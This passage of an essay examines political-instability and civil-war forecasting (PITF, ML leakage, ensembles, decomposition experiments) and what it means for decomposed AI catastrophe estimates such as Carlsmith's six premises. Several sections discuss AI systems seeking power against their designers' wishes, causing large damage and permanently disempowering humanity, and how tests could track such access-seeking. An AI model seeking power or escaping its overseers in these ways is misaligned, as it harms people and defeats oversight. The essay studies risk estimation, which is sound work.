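Their test would be conclusive only if the added measures recorded violence at least as well as Polity's coders did. If those measures missed low-level intimidation that the coders noticed, factionalism would keep its effect even if Vreeland were right.

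The separate results for each type of instability are more informative. For civil war, partial democracies with factionalism had 28.5 times the odds of full autocracies. Those without it had only 2.7 times the odds, with an interval from 0.6 to 12, so they may have been no riskier. This fits both Vreeland's account and the view that polarised elites cause wars. For adverse regime changes, the odds ratios were 157 with factionalism and 13 without it. Many of these changes, such as bloodless coups, involve little violence, so existing violence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

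But the results for regime changes involve another overlap, because most of these changes are falls of at least six points on the Polity scale, and the regime categories come from components of the same scale. A full autocracy is already near the bottom and has little room to fall, so it looks safer than other regimes almost by definition.

Baillie and colleagues point out that such overlaps don't invalidate a forecast, as long as coders settle the regime type before the forecaster makes a prediction. Existing violence is a good predictor of worse violence. The overlap matters when someone concludes that factionalism causes wars, or expects the model to predict them before any trouble begins.

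### Choosing the steps of an AI risk model

A variable in an instability model raises or lowers the odds of an onset, while a step in a decomposed model has to happen before the outcome can. Modelers can still make some of the same mistakes with both.

Vreeland's objection suggests that modellers should define each step without reference to the outcome. Two people should be able to agree that a step has happened without knowing whether a catastrophe followed. Otherwise they may classify the step according to how things turned out.

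A step should also be observable. Forecasters could no longer use PITF's original model properly once updates to its discrimination variable stopped. For this reason, Baillie and colleagues considered only variables with public, regularly updated data. An AI risk model likewise needs steps that someone can check again next year. Otherwise, its probabilities will change only when its author's opinions do.

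Finally, the answer should change when the step varies within a plausible range. Baillie and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that became unstable. Their two-year model gave the Central African Republic a 30% risk in 2002, but only 11% without regime type. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, leaving it out only raised the risk from 10% to 11%. Regime type was still worth tracking there, because the model would have given Côte d'Ivoire a 31% risk if it had been a partial democracy with factionalism.

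In a model that multiplies the probabilities of its steps, every probability affects the product, but one already near 100% can't raise it much. Raising Carlsmith's sixth premise from 95% to 100% would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, so better evidence on that premise would hardly improve the estimate.

Carlsmith's third premise matters much more. It holds that building AI systems that don't seek power against their designers' wishes is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use. With the other figures unchanged, lowering its probability from 40% to 10% would cut the total from 5.1% to 1.3%. The wording doesn't mention a catastrophe either, although people looking back after one would probably be quicker to say the problem had been hard.

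The third premise is hard to observe. Difficulty has no agreed unit, so two experts could study the same systems and disagree about whether one kind was "much harder" to build. A modeller could replace difficulty with something countable, such as the share of specified tests in which new systems try to gain access that their task doesn't require. That would be a narrower claim, and good behaviour in tests might not carry over to actual use, but people could see whether the share was rising or falling.

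The fourth premise, that systems in use seek power and cause roughly $1 trillion or more in damage, has nearly the opposite strengths. Damage on that scale would be hard to miss, although investigators would still have to show that a system had sought power against its designers' wishes. The premise's probability can also still rise, and an increase from 65% to 100% would bring the total to 7.9%.

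Its weakness is that it may describe the beginning of the catastrophe, just as voter intimidation may be the beginning of a civil war. Multiplying the probabilities can still be correct, because the chain rule allows one step to be an early stage of the next. But if a system did no visible harm until it could take control, the fourth and fifth premises would come true almost together, and the fourth would give no useful warning. A threshold of $1 billion would probably give an earlier signal, but it would require an extra step to estimate how often such incidents grow a thousandfold.

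These criteria are a weaker check than the one Ward, Greenhill and Bakke had, since they could remove a variable and see whether the predictions got worse. An AI risk modeller can change a step and see how much the answer changes, but a step can have a large effect on the answer without making it more accurate.

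## How was overfitting found, and what is its equivalent in an AI risk model?

Researchers found the best-known errors of this kind in conflict forecasting by rerunning other people's code. In 2016 a machine-learning model seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, and three other articles found that complex models did better. These gains almost vanished when two computer scientists corrected the errors, which had let information about the test cases into the models. An AI risk model has no test cases, but its maker can adjust the steps and their probabilities until the product matches an opinion they already held, in which case the product adds nothing to that opinion.

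### The random forest that seemed to predict civil wars

In 2016 the political scientist David Muchlinski and three colleagues published an article in *Political Analysis* about a random forest they had fitted to 7,140 country-years with 116 civil war onsets. The forest had an AUC of 0.91, while logistic regressions based on three well-known models of civil war scored between 0.77 and 0.82. The article also reported that the forest correctly predicted nine of 20 onsets in new data, and that the regressions predicted none.

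The AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of quiet cases flagged by mistake. Wang (2018), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, noticed that the area under one of the article's curves was visibly larger than the reported 0.91, and it turned out to be 0.97. The 0.91 came from cross-validation, which fits a model to most of the data, tests it on the rest and repeats this until every case has been tested. But the researchers had drawn the curve with a model fitted to the whole dataset, so the model was classifying cases it had already been fitted to.

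The probabilities were also far too high. The average forecast was 33.6%, but onsets made up only 1.6% of the cases, so the model implied about 2,400 onsets when there were 116. The researchers had removed many of the cases without onsets before fitting, so they probably repeated the State Failure Task Force's base-rate error.

The test on new data looked even worse. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, found that the data file for this test lacked some of the variables that the model needed. The posted code instead drew 737 probabilities at random from the forecasts for old cases and attached them to the new ones. Such forecasts contain no information about the new cases. They can still seem to predict some wars, because a model with an average forecast of 34% gives many cases a high probability.

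Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then refitted the model to 1945–1989 and tested it on 1990–2000. Its average precision was 0.43 on the data used for fitting and 0.07 on the later years.

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, accepted that two of their figures were wrong. They said their test on new data had been genuine, but that a team member had posted the wrong code and later lost parts of the original. They rebuilt the analysis and got similar results. They also objected to splitting the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War abruptly changed the pattern of civil wars. That may well explain part of the drop, but a forecaster working in 1989 would have faced the same change.

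They stood by their conclusion that random forests predict civil war better than logistic regression, citing Wang's own results, which still favoured machine learning, and a 2017 article by Colaresi and Mahmood.

### Four articles with the same conclusion

The rebuilt analysis contained another error, which the earlier critics had missed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, searched for recent work on civil war prediction and found 124 papers. Fifteen focused on predicting civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of the 12, the only four that had claimed complex models did better than logistic regression.

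The fourth article, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, reported accuracy instead of AUC. The table gives the best score of each type of model before and after the correction.

| Article | What leaked | Complex model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 random forest article, rebuilt version | Missing values filled in with the help of test outcomes | AUC 0.95, then 0.64 | AUC 0.83, then 0.68 |
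| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reuse of a filled-in dataset from the 2016 article | AUC 0.91, then 0.75 | AUC 0.77, then 0.79 |
| Wang | Reuse of the same dataset | AUC 0.94, then 0.82 | AUC 0.80, then 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Variables that recorded the outcome | Accuracy 99.0%, then 97.4% | Accuracy 98.7%, then 97.2% |

Wang corrected the 2016 article's graphs but reused its data, and Colaresi and Mahmood also reused the data. Three articles that seemed to confirm one another therefore depended on the same faulty dataset.

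Kaufman, Kraft and Sen predicted whether a country was at war, including wars already under way. They compared their models with a baseline that always predicts peace, which was right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a baseline that repeats the previous year's outcome. It was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

These corrections remove the evidence that complex models were better, but they don't prove that such models can't help. The corrected score of 0.64 is itself unreliable, because more than 95% of the values in that test dataset were missing. Most of the variables in these datasets also change slowly, which gives a flexible model little to learn from. Mueller and Rauh's random forest, which used monthly news, did find some signs of new conflicts. Still, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) found that models using only a country's recent conflict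 record matched or beat more complex ones across several countries.

### How filled-in data can contain the answer

The error in the 2016 data is easiest to see with one variable. Suppose agricultural exports average 15% of GDP in countries where a war starts and 10% elsewhere, with much overlap. Many figures are missing, so a researcher uses a program to estimate them. If the program's input includes the outcomes, it will tend to fill in about 15% where a war started and about 10% where none did. The forecasting model can then infer from the filled-in figures whether a war started.

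When Kapoor and Narayanan plotted this variable, the real values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all. The random forest gained more from this separation than the regressions did, because it can learn that peaceful cases fall within a narrow band of values. In a simple logistic regression, risk can only rise or only fall as the value increases.

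They also simulated the error with a single weak predictor. With complete data, no method could classify more than about 69% of the simulated cases correctly. The model appeared to do better the more values they deleted and filled in this way, even though deleting values should make the task harder.

Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types of leakage in all. Each has a simple example in instability forecasting.

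| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | A researcher scores a model on the same wars used to fit it. |
| Preparing training and test data together | A program uses the war that broke out in 2005 to fill in a missing export figure for 2005. |
| Choosing variables on all the data | A researcher keeps a variable because it helps to predict wars in the test years, as happened in PITF's test. |
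| Duplicates | The same war appears under two country names, once in the training data and once in the test data. |
| Variables that give away the outcome | A model uses the length of a war to predict whether one starts, though only countries with wars have a length. |
| Data from the future | A model uses a country's wars in 2014 and 2016 to "predict" 2015. |
| Related cases | Training and test data both include Mali, but the researcher claims the model works for countries it has never covered. |
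| Unrepresentative test cases | A researcher leaves out countries that came close to war, which are the hardest to classify. |

Many other fields share this problem with political science. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

### Tuning a model to one test

Trying many models can also overfit a test, even if each run follows the rules. Suppose a test period has 20 onsets, and a researcher tries 100 worthless models that each flag a fifth of all countries at random. Each model will catch four onsets on average. But if the models are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one catches nine or more. A researcher who publishes only the best model would then report a recall of at least 45%, when its true recall is 20%. Real variants of a model resemble one another,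 so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the researcher tries more versions.

Cross-validation doesn't prevent overfitting if the researcher uses the same run to choose the model and to score it. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg showed this with 2,000 artificial cases and 90 variables that were unrelated to the outcome. They tuned a random forest on 1,500 of the cases. The best version seemed to predict the outcome well when they scored it on those same cases, but it did about as well as guessing on the other 500.

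They also surveyed three leading political science journals and found 17 articles that used cross-validation to tune a model and 11 that used it to estimate a model's error. A reader who sees only the word "cross-validated" therefore can't tell whether the score is fair.

The safest remedy is to have someone else keep the test data secret until the models are final, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend where possible. The VIEWS competition went further by scoring forecasts made before the months they covered.

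### A dispute over eleven onsets

Theory may offer some protection against overfitting, because a researcher who chooses variables on theoretical grounds is less free to search for ones that happen to fit. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) argued that theory also makes forecasts more accurate. Their data came from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which sorts events into more than 300 categories, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. They selected the kinds of event that should come before a war according to theories of escalation. Their model had an AUC of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months, higher than those of four alternatives that were less guided by theory.

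Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) reran the analysis in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* and reached the opposite result. Beger and Ward had worked on the forecasts of irregular leadership changes. The three argued that the theory-based model scored best only because Blair and Sambanis had smoothed the curves used to calculate the AUC. With unsmoothed curves, several alternatives did better. They also found that Blair and Sambanis had built two of the comparison models incorrectly, and had scored their forecasts for early 2016 against ongoing civil wars instead of new ones.

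Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, called these criticisms misguided or inconsequential. They argued that the dispute was over a "minor technical question" about smoothing. They also reported further tests in which their model matched or outperformed the alternatives on a range of measures.

The choice of curve matters because the test data contained only 11 onsets. An unsmoothed curve rises in steps, and with 11 onsets each step is nine percentage points of recall. Smoothing replaces the steps with a continuous curve whose shape depends partly on an assumption. Both methods are defensible, but if the model that scores best changes with the method, there are too few onsets to tell which model is better.

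Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion using the smoothed curves that Blair and Sambanis preferred. The 95% interval for the theory-based model's AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95 at one month and from 0.64 to 0.93 at six months. None of its advantages over the four alternatives was statistically significant. So this test provides no good evidence that theory made the forecasts better or worse. Scoring the forecasts against ongoing wars was a more straightforward mistake.

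Nine of the 12 papers that Kapoor and Narayanan checked gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Readers of those papers could easily have mistaken a chance difference for a real one.

### Newer models and the order of time

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports another high score, an AUC of 0.95 for a random forest, using 5,830 country-years from 2000 to 2023. The abstract doesn't say whether the test years came after the training years, which makes the score hard to interpret. Instability occurred in 11.4% of the country-years, six times PITF's base rate for onsets. The events may therefore include continuing instability, which a model can predict easily if it has data from the years on either side.

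Splitting data by time can change which model looks best. After correcting Wang's data, Kapoor and Narayanan tested the models first on randomly chosen cases and then on the years after 1988. The best complex model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77, and the best logistic regression's only from 0.81 to 0.80. Splitting by time takes little extra work. *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression* (2026), which uses similar data, covering regions over many years, sets aside a quarter of the years for testing.

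Language models bring new forms of leakage. Researchers often backtest them by asking about past events as if they were still in the future. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. One dataset contained only questions that had been settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have been settled by then if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw.

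Internet searches are a bigger problem. Researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date, but websites update old pages and add links to recent news. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked 393 settled questions. For 41% of them, Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer, despite the date limit. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.

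El Lahib and colleagues then tested a language model on 93 of the questions with a revealing page, varying which pages it was given. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer itself, its score was 0.11. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because these 93 were chosen because they had leaks.

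Better filters reduce leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that date-limited searches raised its measure of leakage by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7 in three language models. An additional check on the information the models used then cut leakage by 83–89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four protections, including a second model that checks the search results for leaks and a block on the websites used to settle the questions.

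A language model's training data may also include reports of the outcome, and even partial memorization of them can greatly improve its score. Suppose that without this leak the model would have given a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If partial memorization moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check can't separate memory from ordinary knowledge, which also goes out of date. They tested five leading models only on events settled after their training data ended, and four of them still did better on the earlier ones. It is more reliable to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the end of the training data, or to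 compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. With these checks, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that had looked suspicious, so a backtest can still be useful if it includes a proper comparison.

### Fitting a model to an opinion

Researchers found most of these errors by checking code, data and search results, and they could measure the damage because the outcomes were known. An AI risk model has no outcomes to overfit, but the modeller usually has an opinion about the answer. If the modeller keeps adjusting the model until the product of its probabilities agrees with that opinion, the opinion has leaked into the model, much as the outcomes leaked into the civil war data.

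Modest changes to the probability of each step can greatly change a model's total. Six steps at 61% each multiply to about 5%, while six at 46% give about 1% and six at 76% give about 19%. Few people could show that 61% is right and 46% is wrong for a question about AI systems that don't exist yet, so a modeller could reach any of these totals without using a number that looked unreasonable.

The modeller can also change the total by choosing different steps. Suppose someone adds a seventh step to Carlsmith's six, that no government shuts the systems down in time, and gives it a 70% probability. The total falls from 5.1% to 3.6%. But the probability of the fifth premise, that the problem grows until humanity has lost power for good, already accounts for the chance that people stop the systems, so the new step may count that chance twice.

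Changing a definition can have a similar effect. Lowering the damage threshold in the fourth premise from $1 trillion to $1 billion makes that premise more likely. It should also make the fifth less likely, because a smaller accident is less likely to grow into a permanent loss of power. If the modeller raises the fourth from 65% to 90% but doesn't lower the fifth, the total rises to 7.1%.

Ranges are no safer if the modeller chooses them after seeing the result. Carlsmith's low and high figures give totals of roughly 1% and 40%, so readers can at least see how uncertain the answer is. A modeller who wanted to defend 5% could narrow each range until the total ran from 3% to 8%, and the result would look more precise without any new evidence.

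Nothing suggests that Carlsmith chose the premises to reach a particular number. But the 2022 note raised the total without giving new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell how far the total was derived from the premises rather than the other way around.

It can be reasonable to change a model because its answer seems wrong. If the product comes to one in a million and the modeller has good reasons to think the risk is much higher, one of the steps may well be badly defined. Engineers and economists revise their models for similar reasons. But it is a mistake to present the revised product as independent support for the opinion that prompted the revision. A modeller can avoid this by writing down a direct estimate of the total risk before building the model, then publishing both numbers and the reasons for any later changes.

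### Safeguards against it

One safeguard is for the modeller to publish the steps, their definitions and the rule for combining them before asking anyone for probabilities. This prevents the modeller from adding or redefining a step because the total came out too high. But people often discover that a definition is unclear only when they try to estimate a step's probability. A public record of changes would let the modeller fix such definitions and let readers check whether the changes all moved the total in the same direction.

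Modellers can also publish the structures they rejected and the total each one gave. If three reasonable ways of dividing up the problem gave 0.5%, 5% and 20%, readers would learn that the choice of structure mattered more than any single probability. This is equivalent to reporting all 100 models instead of the best one. But it depends on modellers' honesty, and the list would be incomplete because they reject many ideas before writing anything down.

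A stronger protection is to have one group build the model and another fill it in. Ideally, different people would estimate each step without seeing the other estimates or the running total, so that nobody could steer the answer alone. This is hard because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The person estimating the fifth step has to know what the first four are, and can probably guess what the model is for. Someone with a strong opinion about AI risk could still skew their estimate.

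Conflict forecasters have tried versions of these safeguards. Blair and Sambanis registered a list of the 30 countries at highest risk before the outcomes were known, although this did not prevent the scoring mistake that Beger and colleagues found. VIEWS separated the people who set the test from most of those who built the models. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a 21-question form that asks researchers to explain why their results don't depend on leakage. They applied it to the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in each. But they already knew the errors, and a researcher can fill in the form incorrectly.

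Carlsmith's original estimate had little of this protection, since Carlsmith both chose the premises and supplied the probabilities. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own probabilities, which partly separates the two jobs. But readers see the published figures first, and those may influence their answers.

Without outcomes, nobody can show that these safeguards make an estimate of AI catastrophe more accurate, but researchers can test whether they change the answer. They could ask a few hundred people for a direct estimate of the risk, then a month later ask them all to assign probabilities to the same set of steps. Only half would see the running product as they worked. If the people who saw it ended up closer to their original estimates, modellers would have good reason to hide the product.

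## Did splitting instability into parts improve forecasts?

Splitting the problem helped instability forecasters less than they had expected. Separate models for civil wars, regime changes or particular regions did little or no better than one simple model. Averaging several models of the same event gave somewhat better forecasts, but averaging is different from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. The most direct evidence on multiplication comes from experiments in which people estimated unfamiliar quantities. Splitting greatly improved their answers when direct guesses were far off and the parts were easier to judge. Otherwise, it often made their answers worse.

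### One model for all kinds of instability

The Task Force's earlier reports contained separate models for different kinds of instability. When Goldstone and colleagues built the global model, they expected to need separate models again, with many variables, their rates of change and the interactions between them. To their surprise, nothing they tried predicted better than a single set of four variables.

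Their results also give a rough idea of what splitting onsets by type of event could have added. They fitted the same four variables to all onsets, and then separately to those that began with a civil war and those that began with an adverse regime change.

| Onsets used for fitting | Number of onsets | Onsets classified correctly | Controls classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 117 | 80.3% | 81.8% |
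| Civil wars | 65 | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Adverse regime changes | 49 | 87.8% | 87.8% |

Together, the two separate versions classify 95 of 114 onsets correctly, or 83%, compared with 80% for the single version, a difference of about three onsets. This small gain might disappear on new data, because two sets of weights nearly always fit the original data better than one, even if the split is meaningless.

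Some causes differed between civil wars and regime changes. High state-led discrimination roughly tripled the odds of civil war but had no clear effect on regime changes. But splitting the events left fewer for each estimate, which made the estimates less precise. For partial democracy with factionalism, the upper end of the 95% interval was about seven times the lower end when all onsets were combined, 17 times for civil wars alone and 55 times for regime changes alone. Conflict among neighbours seemed irrelevant to regime changes with one set of controls, but was statistically significant with the other two.

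Goldstone and colleagues also fitted the model to sub-Saharan Africa alone, where its average accuracy was 85%. This suggests forecasters didn't need a separate list of variables for the region with the most onsets. It doesn't show that each variable mattered equally in every region, because the researchers estimated new weights for Africa.

Bowlsby and colleagues, who documented the model's later decline, report that several generations of work found no gain in accuracy from modelling types or regions separately. Their own results suggest that differences between decades were a bigger problem.

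### Which countries are vulnerable, and when

Another way to split the problem is to ask whether a country is vulnerable to a crisis and, if so, when one will come. Statisticians studying cancer developed this approach around 1950, because some patients were cured while others, who looked equally healthy, would relapse. Beger, Hill and colleagues (2025) apply it to military coups in *Splitting it Up*. They call it a split-population model because it treats the countries in the data as a mixture of vulnerable and immune ones.

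The forecast is the product of two probabilities:

P(event this year) = P(vulnerable, given no event so far) × P(event this year, given vulnerable and no event so far)

The second probability is the hazard. The first falls as a country stays quiet:

P(vulnerable after t quiet years) = πS(t) / [πS(t) + 1 − π]

Here π is the probability that the country was vulnerable at the start, and S(t) is the probability that a vulnerable country stays quiet for t years.

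Suppose that 40 of 100 countries are vulnerable to coups, each with a 10% chance of one every year, and the other 60 are immune. A country picked at random has a 4% chance of a coup in the first year (0.40 × 0.10). After ten years, about 14 of the vulnerable countries will have avoided a coup, along with all 60 immune ones. A country that has gone ten years without a coup therefore has a 19% chance of being vulnerable (14/74) and a 1.9% chance of a coup in the next year. After 20 years without a coup, that chance falls to about 0.75%. A vulnerable country's yearly chance of a coup is still 10%, but a long period without one makes it more likely that the country was immune all along.

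A standard duration model assumes that every country will have a coup eventually. In the first year of the example, it would give all 100 countries a 4% chance, which is too low for the vulnerable ones and too high for the rest.

In practice, researchers estimate π separately for each country from its characteristics. To forecast irregular leadership changes, Beger and colleagues measured whether each variable varied more between countries or over time. They used income per head and political repression, which differ mostly between countries, to estimate vulnerability, and variables that change quickly, such as protests, to estimate timing. This makes sense because slow-moving variables are of little use for predicting when a conflict will start.

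Nobody can observe whether a country is immune, so Beger and colleagues followed the usual convention of labeling a country vulnerable during a quiet period if an event ended that period, and not vulnerable if the period was still going when the data stopped. They acknowledged that some of the second group might later prove vulnerable.

The coup example in *Splitting it Up* shows how imprecise the resulting estimates can be. It covers 290 coups in 5,463 country-years from 1960 to 2000. Military rule and instability clearly shortened the expected time to a coup. But none of the seven variables used to estimate vulnerability was statistically significant, including an index that earlier researchers had designed to measure a country's underlying risk of a coup. Significance is a poor guide to predictive value, but these results suggest that the data couldn't separate vulnerable from immune countries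 very well.

The split can also make no difference. In one of the models of leadership changes, Thailand's estimated probability of being vulnerable stayed at 1 throughout, so every change in its forecast came from the timing part.

*Splitting it Up* reports that allowing for immune cases can significantly improve predictions over standard duration models. That is plausible where many countries are immune. The leadership forecasts can't show how large the benefit was, because all seven models behind them used the split.

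### Starting, continuing and succeeding

A transition model separates the start of a war from its continuation. Beck, Epstein and colleagues (2001), in *Alternative Models of Dynamics in Binary Time-Series–Cross-Section Models*, applied one to the Task Force's data on state failure. It has two equations:

P(failure this year, given none last year) = Φ(xβ)

P(failure this year, given failure last year) = Φ(xα)

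Here x stands for the country's variables, and Φ turns a weighted score into a probability. The two sets of weights, β and α, let a variable such as poverty have one effect on whether a failure starts and another on whether it continues. A common shortcut uses one equation and adds last year's outcome as an extra variable, which assumes that poverty affects both equally. Beck and colleagues argue that researchers should test this assumption before relying on it.

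If a country has a 2% chance of going to war in any peaceful year and an 85% chance of staying at war from one year to the next, it will be at war in about 12% of years over the long run. A model that ignored whether the country was at war the year before would give a chance of about 12% every year, which is six times too high after a peaceful year and far too low after a year of war.

This split greatly improves forecasts of whether a country will be at war. Most of the improvement comes from knowing that wars tend to continue, which a forecaster can capture by repeating last year's outcome. The split helps less with forecasting onsets, where its main benefit is to keep ongoing wars from distorting the weights. PITF got the same benefit by leaving out countries that were already unstable. Beck and colleagues found that ignoring last year's outcome gave misleading results, but they compared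 the models only on the data used to fit them.

The VIEWS entry that models how countries move between states of conflict uses a similar split and did well in the live ranking, but the ranking included no unsplit version of it for comparison.

Hurdle models split a forecast of deaths into whether there will be any and how many there will be if so:

expected deaths = P(at least one death) × average deaths, given at least one

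If the chance of violence is 5% and an average of 60 people die when it occurs, the expected number of deaths is three. Estimating these two parts separately suits conflict data, in which most country-months have no deaths and a few have thousands. The causes may differ too, since a disputed election might start the violence while the army's weapons determine how many people die. But we can't tell from the VIEWS rankings how much this split helps, because the competing models differed in many other ways.

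Coups divide naturally into attempts and successes:

P(successful coup) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose 8,000 country-years contain 400 attempts, of which 200 succeeded. The probability of an attempt is 5% and the probability that an attempt succeeds is 50%. Multiplying them gives 2.5%. Counting the successes directly gives 200/8,000, which is also 2.5%. The number of attempts cancels out, so the split doesn't change the estimate.

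Splitting becomes useful when each part can be estimated from different data. Suppose attempts have become rarer, with only 20 in the latest decade, of which ten succeeded. A rate of successful attempts based on those ten has a typical error of about 32%. If the success rate has stayed close to 50% for many decades, the forecaster can take the rate of attempts from the latest decade and the success rate from the whole record, which reduces the typical error to about 23%. But if the success rate has recently changed, the estimate will look more precise than it is.

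### Averaging models based on different theories

Forecasters can also give each theory its own model and average the results. Each model forecasts the whole event, and the ensemble combines them:

ensemble probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The p's are the models' probabilities and the w's are weights that add up to 1. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, adapted a method from weather forecasting for setting these weights. They fitted the models to one period, set the weights using the models' forecasts for a second, and tested the ensemble on a third.

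A model gets more weight if its forecasts for the second period were accurate and its correct forecasts differed from those of the other models. In an example with six models of US presidential elections, the one with the smallest past errors got a weight of only 0.001 for 2008, presumably because the other models already contained most of its information.

Montgomery and colleagues also forecast whether each of 29 countries around the Pacific and Indian Oceans would have an insurgency in each month of 2010.

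| Forecast | Weight | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression that lets some effects vary between groups of cases | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Regression with 27 variables from event data | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Crude regression with four variables | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Simple average of the three | | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Weighted ensemble | | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The ensemble's Brier score was a third lower than that of the best single model. Even the simple average had a better Brier score than any single model, although one of the three was nearly worthless. But the ensemble ranked the cases no better than the first regression did. That regression had predicted too many insurgencies, and the ensemble method rescales each model's probabilities before averaging them. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better calibration, which a forecaster could perhaps have achieved by rescaling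 one model's probabilities.

The test was also fairly easy. Only about 35 of its 348 country-months had an insurgency, and the models had to predict whether an insurgency was present, not whether a new one would begin.

Beger and colleagues used the same method to combine seven themes in their forecasts of irregular leadership changes. The table shows each theme's AUC for the test period, May 2012 to March 2014.

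| Theme | Weight | AUC, monthly forecasts | AUC, yearly forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion from neighbouring countries | 0.681 | 0.814 | 0.911 |
| Internal conflict | 0.290 | 0.743 | 0.950 |
| Public discontent | 0.007 | 0.820 | 0.929 |
| Leader's characteristics | 0.006 | 0.776 | 0.750 |
| Global instability, loosely based on PITF's model | 0.006 | 0.726 | 0.919 |
| Protest | 0.006 | 0.752 | 0.986 |
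| Finance | 0.006 | 0.787 | 0.876 |
| Ensemble | | 0.839 | 0.959 |

In the monthly test, the ensemble did slightly better than the best theme, public discontent, and much better than the average theme, which had an AUC of 0.774. Contagion had scored best in the period used to set the weights, so a forecaster choosing a single theme beforehand would probably have picked it over public discontent and got an AUC of 0.814. Still, with only eight events in the test, a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

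In the yearly version, the protest theme beat the ensemble, even though its weight in the ensemble was 0.006. Protest also had the best yearly score in the period used to set the weights, so a forecaster who picked the best theme from that period would have beaten the ensemble. The weights came from monthly forecasts, which may be why protest's weight was too low.

The evidence therefore supports averaging more as a way to avoid relying on a bad model than as a way to beat the best one. Montgomery and colleagues found the same in their forecasts of the 2004 and 2008 elections. In both years, at least one model came closer to the result than the ensemble did, but the ensemble avoided the large errors that some other models made.

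### Why averaging is safer than multiplying

Suppose the true probability of an event is 10%. One forecaster averages five models that should each give 10%, while another multiplies the probabilities of five steps, which should each be 63%. Each forecaster mistakenly enters one number at a third of its proper value.

| Method | Correct total | Total with one number too low | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
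| Averaging five models | 10% | 8.7% | 13% too low |
| Multiplying five steps | 10% | 3.3% | 67% too low |

The bad number has only a fifth of the weight in the average, so the other four keep the result close to 10%. But when the five numbers are multiplied, the result is also a third of what it should be, even though the other four are perfect.

Averaging gives this protection only if no single model has too much weight. If a theme with a weight of 0.006 in the leadership ensemble were wrong by 50 percentage points, the forecast would move by only 0.3 points. The same mistake in the contagion theme would move it by 34 points. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share, such as a false figure in a dataset they all use.

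The success of ensembles is therefore not evidence for models like Carlsmith's. Each model in an ensemble produces a complete estimate, whereas each of Carlsmith's six premises covers only one part of the path to a catastrophe. An ensemble for AI risk would average several complete estimates, which might each come from a different decomposed model.

### Direct guesses and decomposed guesses

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa called decomposition the spirit of decision analysis, and early experiments suggested that it rarely did harm. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested this more carefully. The researchers recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of US car accidents in a year. Some guessed directly, while the others estimated several parts, which the researchers multiplied together.

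The table shows average error ratios. An error ratio is the estimate divided by the true value, or the true value divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exactly right, and a ratio of 10 means it was ten times the true value or a tenth of it.

| Quantity | Direct guess | Decomposed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
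| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made each year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents each year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made each year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |

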